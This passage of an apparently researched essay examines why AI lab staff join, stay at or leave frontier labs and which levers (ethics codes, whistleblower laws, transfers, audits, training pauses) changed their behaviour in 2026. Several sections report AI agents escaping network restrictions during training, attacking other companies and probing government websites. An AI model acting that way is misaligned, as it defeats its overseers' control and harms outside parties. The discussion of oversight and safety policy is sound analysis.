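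These results don't contradict the AI Impacts surveys. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and thinks misinformation is already doing harm can reasonably name misinformation. Some of the 4 percent who named "alignment and control", a separate category, may also have had a catastrophe in mind. But the open question is more useful for predicting behaviour, because a worry that comes up only when somebody asks about it directly is probably too weak to make a researcher turn down a job.

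Agreement with a statement about risk can be just as weak. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading AI conference, and 111 responded (10 percent). Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Similarly, 42 percent thought artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far off to worry about.

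The least worried people in Field's survey were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to read about them. Only about 18 of the 111 respondents worked in industry, which is too few to draw conclusions about frontier labs.

### Inside the labs

Evidence about frontier lab staff comes mostly from interviews with small numbers of people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, and four others had previously worked at one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research, which makes recursive self-improvement possible, as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

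The interviews also showed a sharp difference in culture between the labs and academia. Lab researchers said they regularly discussed scenarios in which AI improves itself, and that their leaders encouraged this. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants thought that the people who left academia for the labs were those who already believed in such scenarios. More sceptical participants pointed out that the labs depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate what their technology can do.

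By November 2026, the worry at the labs had become more specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at both companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". People who talk to a reporter are not a random sample, so these accounts show that serious doubts exist at both companies but not how common they are.

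*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports that 82 percent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42 percent cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity. Nearly three-quarters of the workers said they would support a pause.

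These numbers are poor evidence about frontier labs. They come from a blog post by a firm called Movchan Agency, and Mousicos presents them at the start of her article without saying how many people answered or where they worked. The headline question also combined concerns about safety, capability and accuracy, so an engineer who kept quiet about a misleading product demonstration would count the same as one who kept quiet about a dangerous test result.

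AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of employees who raise concerns about AI, worked with Coventry University to open an anonymous survey to the right people, staff of six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their employers respond. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. People with a grievance are probably more likely to take part, so the survey may be a better guide to what stops people from speaking up than to how many are stopped.

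### From worrying to acting

| What people said or did | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons | AI researchers, 2019 | 31% |
| Signed the letter against Project Maven | Google staff, 2018 | About 5% |
| Resigned over Project Maven | Google staff, 2018 | About 0.015% |
| Signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | About 2% to 10%, depending on the company |
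| Turned down a frontier lab because of the danger | Researchers with an offer | Unknown |
| Left a frontier lab because of the danger | Frontier lab staff | Unknown |

Far fewer people act than say they would, but the gap is smaller than the table shows. Project Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Most Google employees were not AI researchers, and some who objected to the contract would have had no reason to resign once the company agreed to let it expire. A fair test would be to ask people what they would do about a particular project and then watch what they did when their employer took it on.

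Counting resignations also misses much of what worried researchers do. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. A company spokesperson said that what OpenAI sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions, so the researchers may be taking too much credit. But if they are even partly right, many of them have had some success by speaking up instead of resigning.

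Across the whole field, researchers who worry about catastrophe could be more likely than others to work at a frontier lab, because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason both to fear it and to want to work on it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 out of 1,000 researchers believe extremely powerful AI is coming soon, and half of these believers worry it will kill everyone. The other 600 are sceptics who don't worry about this. If the labs recruit 30 percent of the worried believers, 50 percent of the unworried believers and 5 percent of the sceptics, they have 190 staff, and 60 of them (32 percent) are worried. Only 17 percent of the 810 researchers outside the labs are worried. In this example, worry makes a believer much less likely to join, yet a survey would find worry nearly twice as common inside the labs as outside.

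The interviews by Field and colleagues fit this pattern, since lab researchers took the danger more seriously than academics did. So to predict who will join, we would have to ask people separately how powerful they expect AI to become and how worried they are, because their estimate of the probability of extinction alone mixes up the two.

### How AI companies differ from weapons programs

| | Weapons programs | Frontier AI labs |
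|---|---|---|
| Employer | A government or its contractors | Private companies competing for customers and staff |
| Leaving | Secrecy made it harder, as did the secret police at Biopreparat | Legally easy, with rivals eager to hire |
| Purpose of the work | Often hidden from most of the staff | Public |
| Hoped-for benefits | Victory or deterrence | Medical cures, scientific discoveries and great wealth |
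| Danger | Obvious if anyone used the weapon | In dispute, even among the staff |
| Pay | Mostly salaries | Salaries and shares |

Public knowledge and an open labour market should make it easier for researchers to refuse dangerous work. They can look up the arguments against a lab before they accept an offer, and Curi notes that the companies largely let researchers say what they like on X. But an open market also makes it easy to leave one lab for another, as Jan Leike did, so high turnover at a lab does not mean people are leaving dangerous work.

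Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that the labs work with unreleased models weeks before anyone outside sees them, and see early data on future models months in advance. If something alarming turns up, employees will have to decide what to do before the public knows about it.

The expected benefits matter more than any other difference in the table. A bomb could at best win a war or prevent one, whereas many AI researchers hope AI will end disease. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion of them by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

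Two researchers who agree that the risk of extinction is 10 percent can disagree about whether to hurry. One who thinks an extra year of safety research would cut the risk to 8 percent should want to slow down, while one who thinks the year would achieve nothing should want to carry on as fast as possible. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk. No survey of AI researchers seems to have included a question about how much a delay would reduce the risk, though the answers should predict support for a slowdown better than estimates of extinction risk do.

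Everyone who designed warheads at Livermore knew what a warhead would do to a city. Findings about how such people overcame moral reluctance don't apply to an engineer who joins OpenAI because she thinks the extinction argument is mistaken.

### The motives, one at a time

**Fear of a rival** applies very well to AI researchers as a reason for staying. It appears in both Anthropic's founding argument and *Pacing the Frontier*, and officials share it. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

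Fear of China in particular seems fairly new among researchers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was to manage 13 problems with AI. The researchers rated the risks of competition between the United States and China lowest, at 1.8 out of 3, while the American public rated them 2.5. The low score doesn't prove that researchers thought the problem unimportant, since they may have doubted that companies and governments could manage it. In 2025, a professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies thought about applications and making money, not about taking over the world. This is one person's impression, but the physicists of 1942 lacked this kind of information about Germany.

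Most people at Los Alamos kept working on the bomb after Germany was no longer a rival. If researchers at AI labs behave the same way, an agreement with China would remove a popular argument for racing, but few of them would stop. Nobody can test this yet, because no rival has dropped out.

**Curiosity** is a reason to join AI labs as well as military programs. Interesting problems were the top attraction in the military survey, and Coxon went into AI because a new language model impressed him. The labs can also offer models and computing power that no university can match. But Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that doctoral students at Berkeley had shaped their dissertations around the research most likely to get them hired by a lab. If this is common, some of what looks like curiosity is a response to the job market.

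Curiosity is a less reliable predictor of who will leave. It led many physicists to leave Los Alamos in 1946, but AI researchers have less reason to go elsewhere to satisfy it while the labs' own models are proving famous theorems.

**Money** is the motive where the older evidence applies least directly to AI researchers. The Russian scientists who said they might work in Iran often earned less than a living wage, while an AI researcher who turns down a job at a frontier lab can usually earn a good salary elsewhere. The wage studies are a better guide, and they suggest that high pay attracts some people who have doubts. Curi reports that pay packages for top researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

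Company shares probably affect whether people stay and speak out more than whether they join. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo risked 85 percent of his family's net worth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and many colleagues with a mortgage would have signed. His case and Coxon's show only that even large sums do not stop everyone from leaving or speaking out.

The findings on **laboratory culture** apply only partly to AI labs. Secrecy about the goal plays almost no role at the frontier labs, and the silence that Gusterson found at Livermore seems much weaker at these labs, since their researchers say that leaders bring up the danger themselves.

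If silence kept people at work in earlier programs, open discussion of the danger should lead more AI researchers to leave. There is no sign that they are leaving in large numbers, even though Anthropic's own alignment researchers have said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Perhaps open discussion has convinced researchers that they are needed, or has made them used to the danger. Selection probably does affect AI labs as it did earlier programs, because people who can't live with the work tend not to apply.

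**The replaceability argument** is common at the labs but predicts little, because anyone can use it, including people who would have taken the job anyway. If it kept people at the labs, the researchers who are hardest to replace should be the most likely to leave, and nobody has checked whether they are.

The professor from China told Field and colleagues that companies with self-improving AI would need fewer researchers, and that "you become irrelevant." If he is right, researchers who now say they will leave when things get dangerous enough may find that by then their leaving has little effect on their company.

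Most people who have started a job carry on with it, and this predicts behaviour better than any of these motives. They kept working at Los Alamos after Germany surrendered and at Livermore after the Cold War ended. The frontier labs are still full of people after a summer in which their models hacked other companies. The best guess is that a particular lab researcher will be doing the same work in six months, whatever reason he gives for it.

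### What nobody has asked

No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of frontier lab staff why they took the job, what other offers they had, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what would make them leave. The closest evidence is a set of interviews with 11 current and former employees, but these covered the risks of automated research and how to govern it. The evidence includes almost no researchers who turned down the labs, so we can't tell which motives distinguish the people who join.

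A useful study would ask employees about their beliefs and then record who was still there a year later. If 10 percent of unworried staff and 15 percent of worried staff leave in a year, the study would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic by itself has enough employees, but they would have to trust that nobody at the company could see their answers.

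The labs already have good data on people deciding whether to join. OpenAI must know what share of candidates accepted its offers in the weeks before and after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The jobs and pay would have been much the same in both periods, so if fewer people accepted afterwards, the danger probably put some of them off, though a few may have disliked the bad publicity. If the rate did not change, even a real incident was not enough to deter people who had offers.

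## What employers and governments did that changed behaviour

The same kind of before-and-after comparison is the fairest way to judge a measure, but it also matters whether the measure changes the project or only who works on it. An order to stop training a model changes the project itself. A right to move to another team changes only the staffing, so a company can let every objector move and still finish the work on time.

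President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to end the American germ-weapons program is an unusually clear case of a government changing researchers' behaviour by changing the project. Until then, scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland had developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax. Afterwards the government destroyed its stocks, and in 1971 Nixon turned part of the site over to cancer research. He gave the order partly because officials had come to think that germ weapons added little to nuclear ones. But the scientists stopped because of the order, and there is no sign that they had changed their minds about the work. The Central Intelligence Agency did not fully comply and secretly kept a small amount of shellfish toxin.

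### Codes of ethics

Adopting a code of ethics is much easier than cancelling a program. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has had one since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions.

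Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half of each group, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, many based on questions programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

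The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. Leaving out the two students who had hardly looked at the code did not change the result.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written such software (43 percent), compared with 21 of the 56 who did not (38 percent). With groups this small, the margin of error on the gap is about 19 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. But the code was a weak safeguard, since about two in five of the developers who saw it were still willing to cheat a regulator.

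The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues report that several studies in other professions found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

Knowing about a real case seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. The comparison was not randomised, however, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Those who knew the story also knew that Volkswagen had been caught and had paid billions, so they may have refused out of caution rather than ethics.

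Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a frontier AI lab, where a code of ethics would probably influence decisions even less. Most people can see that cheating on an emissions test is wrong, but AI researchers disagree about whether their work is dangerous, and the ACM code does not specify what chance of catastrophe is too high.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Some Volkswagen engineers raised objections with their managers, as McNamara and colleagues point out, but did not go to the authorities. At OpenAI, the exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign discouraged former employees from speaking by threatening their shares. The company withdrew the threat in May 2024, within days of Vox publishing the terms. No court or regulator had ordered it to, so publicity is the obvious explanation, probably helped by staff anger.

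The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal. The signers asked companies to give up such agreements, let staff report risks anonymously to the board and to regulators, and not punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

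It is harder to say whether people then spoke more freely. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later, most of the AI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave theirs, but OpenAI had endorsed that statement, so signing it was much safer. A better test would be to count the former employees who criticised OpenAI after it released them from the old exit agreement, but nobody seems to have done this.

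In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Their complaint is the best-known use of existing whistleblower rules against a frontier lab, but no result seems to have become public.

### Whistleblower laws

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects |
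|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law |
| EU AI Act | Whistleblower protection since August 2026 | People who report breaches of the Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in Congress since May 2025 | AI employees who report lawbreaking or a "substantial and specific" danger |
| Amendment to the annual US defence bill | Proposed in June 2026 | Much the same people, and contractors |
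| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | AI company staff, as part of a much broader law |

SB 53 is the only American law among these, and it is narrow. It protects a warning about a danger only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also limited protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so the law would probably not have protected him if he had reported his fears to the state while still at Anthropic.

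The EU AI Act covers more people, because it extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to anyone who learns of a breach through work. But it protects reports of breaches of the Act, so it may not help an employee who is worried about something that is legal. It also does little for the many frontier lab employees who live in the United States.

The federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced would protect employees who warn about dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who warns a government body that a model could break out of its test environment, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. The federal standard of a "substantial and specific" danger has existed for decades, but it applies to government employees.

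Under Grassley's bill, a company that retaliated might have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages and damages, according to Capitol Releases. These remedies come after the harm, and a researcher who gets her job back two years later has missed the decision she wanted to influence. AIWI therefore wants courts to be able to stop apparent retaliation early. It also wants the law to protect people who go to the public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

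Grassley's best chance of a vote was to attach the protections to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes versions of that bill that had passed the full House and a Senate committee by mid-October. The whistleblower amendment still had to be included in the final text, and none of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December.

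There is almost no evidence yet of how these laws affect behaviour. No case under SB 53 seems to have become public, and California's attorney general is not due to start publishing annual summaries of staff reports until 2027. The visible change so far is in company documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). A low number of staff reports would not prove much, because it could mean that employees had few worries or that they did not trust the law.

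### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The most recent test of freedom to speak came on October 1, 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine it. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

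OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The three deny leaking confidential information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI reportedly fired them after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

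Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company does need rules against leaks, and Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI argued it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust". But colleagues who believe the three lost their jobs for talking to outside researchers will be more careful, even if that belief is wrong. The three say this is already happening, which is plausible but untested, because there is no count of how often OpenAI staff raised concerns before and after October.

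SB 53 might not have protected them. Two of the three probably held jobs the law covers, but it protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them. It does not clearly protect a conversation with a nonprofit evaluator. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information, and to explain what the three had shared and with whom.

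### Freedom to choose projects

A conscience clause lets an employee refuse certain work and keep the job. The best evidence on how many people would use one comes from medicine. Italian law has let doctors refuse to perform abortions since 1978, and according to the health ministry, around two-thirds of gynaecologists have done so in recent years. Some refuse for reasons other than morality, since the work brings little prestige and falls heavily on the few who accept it. Still, many people will use a right to refuse when they lose little by doing so.

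Technology companies have offered something weaker. In October 2018, after the protests at Google, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended his company's military contracts but wrote that employees could seek a transfer to other work. Microsoft does not seem to have published how many did. Many employees might want a transfer, since about a quarter of the AI professionals in the small 2020 survey by Georgetown University's security centre felt negative about work funded by the Defense Department. But people may stay on a project they dislike if moving would set back their careers.

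Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people on a team of 100 object to a military project. Without a conscience clause, four resign and six carry on unhappily. With one, all ten move to other teams, so the project loses more people but the company loses none. This is good for the employees, but it can be bad for everybody else, because none of the 90 people still on the project object to it and there may be nobody left to raise the alarm if it becomes more dangerous.

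Transfers also help only people who object to one part of what their employer does. A Google engineer who disliked Project Maven could work on maps. A move to safety research could not satisfy Coxon, who objected to the race that all of Anthropic was in. Anthropic later moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work, according to Shaya Zarkesh. The company made this decision, so it is not evidence of what staff would choose, but it probably changed the balance of research more than voluntary transfers would have.

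### The pauses of 2026

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By July 20 | OpenAI suspends internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| July 28 | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August 7 | OpenAI decides that its next model, Astra, may be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
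| August 14 | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than Astra |
| September 20 | An OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training, which leads to a wider pause that ends on October 1 |

OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models it meant to release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as the triggers. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gave safety research priority when moving work to more secure computer systems. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

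The September pause was broader. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent had found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. By the time it announced this, it had also disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes growing pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down.

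These pauses are good evidence that an order from leadership can stop capability work quickly, at least for a while. Researchers who had trained the most capable models one week did not do so the next, whatever they thought of the risk. It is much less clear that the researchers' overall effort shifted. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the company began training a more powerful model between them. The pauses may have delayed some models by a few weeks without changing what anyone expected to build.

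#### Did staff pressure cause them?

Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, partly in response to the July letter. OpenAI does not mention pressure from employees in its explanations, but a company has reason to say it acted on evidence instead.

The letter could not have caused the earliest steps, because they came before it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had already suspended access to its long-running model. OpenAI also restricted other research immediately after the Hugging Face attack. The letter could have influenced the August and September pauses, but each followed a new incident or test result.

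Better evidence comes from a warning that failed. Months before the attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. Constantin reports that the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. After the attack, OpenAI required much wider monitoring of training and testing. The employees' argument had been just as good before the attack, so the attack probably made the difference. But by August far more employees had also spoken out, and OpenAI knew more about Astra.

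Executives may also have worried about losing staff. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other leaders of safety or alignment work. Axios does not give their reasons for leaving, and Freedman was not present when OpenAI made its decision. Most likely, the incidents caused the pauses, and staff pressure made them easier to order or somewhat longer.

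#### Anthropic

Anthropic's record is less consistent. In June 2026 it called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August it published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards it described. But by November it had delayed its next large training run.

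Anthropic may have been willing to slow down only if others did, which would fit both the call in June and the refusal in August. OpenAI had paused by the time Anthropic delayed its run, but Coxon had also resigned and Dario Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace. Any of these could explain the delay. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to look careful and to keep up.

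### Outside auditors

An auditor inside a lab can tell people things the company might not, but can't stop a project. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Their report, which they called brief, showed how large the attack had been and how badly the agents had behaved. Coxon resigned soon after it came out. He had several other reasons, but this is a rare case in which we can connect an audit with a researcher's decision.

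On September 12, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The three dismissed employees feared that the company would use their case to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing evaluators in and that it agreed with their recommendations. The dispute shows the main weakness of voluntary audits. The company chooses which auditors to invite and which employees may talk to them, but auditors depend on people like Korbak to show them where to look.

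Outside oversight would also make a pause easier to check. In their letter of October 29, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to continue its pause until there was independent oversight. OpenAI later said the pause had ended four weeks before the letter, so even members of Congress apparently found it hard to know what the company was training.

### The employers' case

Companies have two serious objections to stronger levers. The first is that a lever can remove careful people from the places where they are most useful. A conscience clause can do this directly, as in the example of the 100-person team. A whistleblower law could do it indirectly if a nervous company responded by showing test results to fewer employees, which would bring compartmentalization back to an industry that has mostly done without it. There is no evidence yet that SB 53 has had this effect, and Freedman thinks the August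 pause had the opposite effect, keeping careful people at OpenAI.

The other objection is that voluntary restraint slows only the companies that practise it. Suppose a careful lab is three weeks ahead of a careless one and pauses for 25 days while its rival carries on. The careless lab is then four days ahead. If the lead was worth having because the careful lab would use it well, the pause has lost that benefit. This is a strong objection to long pauses by a single company, but a weak one to whistleblower protection, which takes up hardly any research time, and to short pauses to fix a fault that could otherwise cause another attack.

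In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs calls for mandatory national safety rules, arguing that no company can meet the challenge alone. Such rules would bind careless American companies too. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A company that asks for rules it does not expect to get can use their absence as an excuse to keep racing. Its support for particular bills is therefore better evidence that it wants regulation than a general call for rules.

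### The levers in order

The table ranks the levers by how good the evidence is that each changed what people did, starting with the best.

| Lever | Evidence of a change | Other explanations | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the top | Fort Detrick stopped making germ weapons, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a time | They explain the order more than the obedience | The project |
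| Collective moratorium | No known violations of the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA | The signers gave up little, and few others could do the work | The project |
| Rules tied to funding | A team destroyed its clones and repeated the work under the 1976 rules | Fear for its reputation | The project |
| Publicity about exit agreements | OpenAI dropped its threat to vested shares | Staff anger and legal risk | Who can speak |
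| Right to refuse work | Most Italian gynaecologists use it, but technology companies have published no figures | Convenience and career | Who does the work |
| Grants for peaceful research | Russian scientists with Western grants were half as willing to work in four countries of concern | Grant holders differed to begin with | Who does the work |
| Outside audits | One report came shortly before a resignation | The attack it described | What people know |
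| Whistleblower law | No known case under the new AI laws | Too new to judge | Who can speak |
| Codes of ethics | No effect in an experiment | The experiment was small and the choices hypothetical | Neither |

A low place in the table can mean that a measure failed or that nobody has tried it properly. Codes of ethics are last because a randomised experiment found no effect. Whistleblower law is just above them because there is hardly any evidence either way, and a single protected warning before a serious accident could move it much higher.

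The order also does not show how long a change lasts. Fort Detrick did not resume making germ weapons, but OpenAI resumed training in less than two weeks. Nixon had ended the program, and the government soon signed a treaty against such weapons. OpenAI still wanted to build the models it had paused, and said in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.
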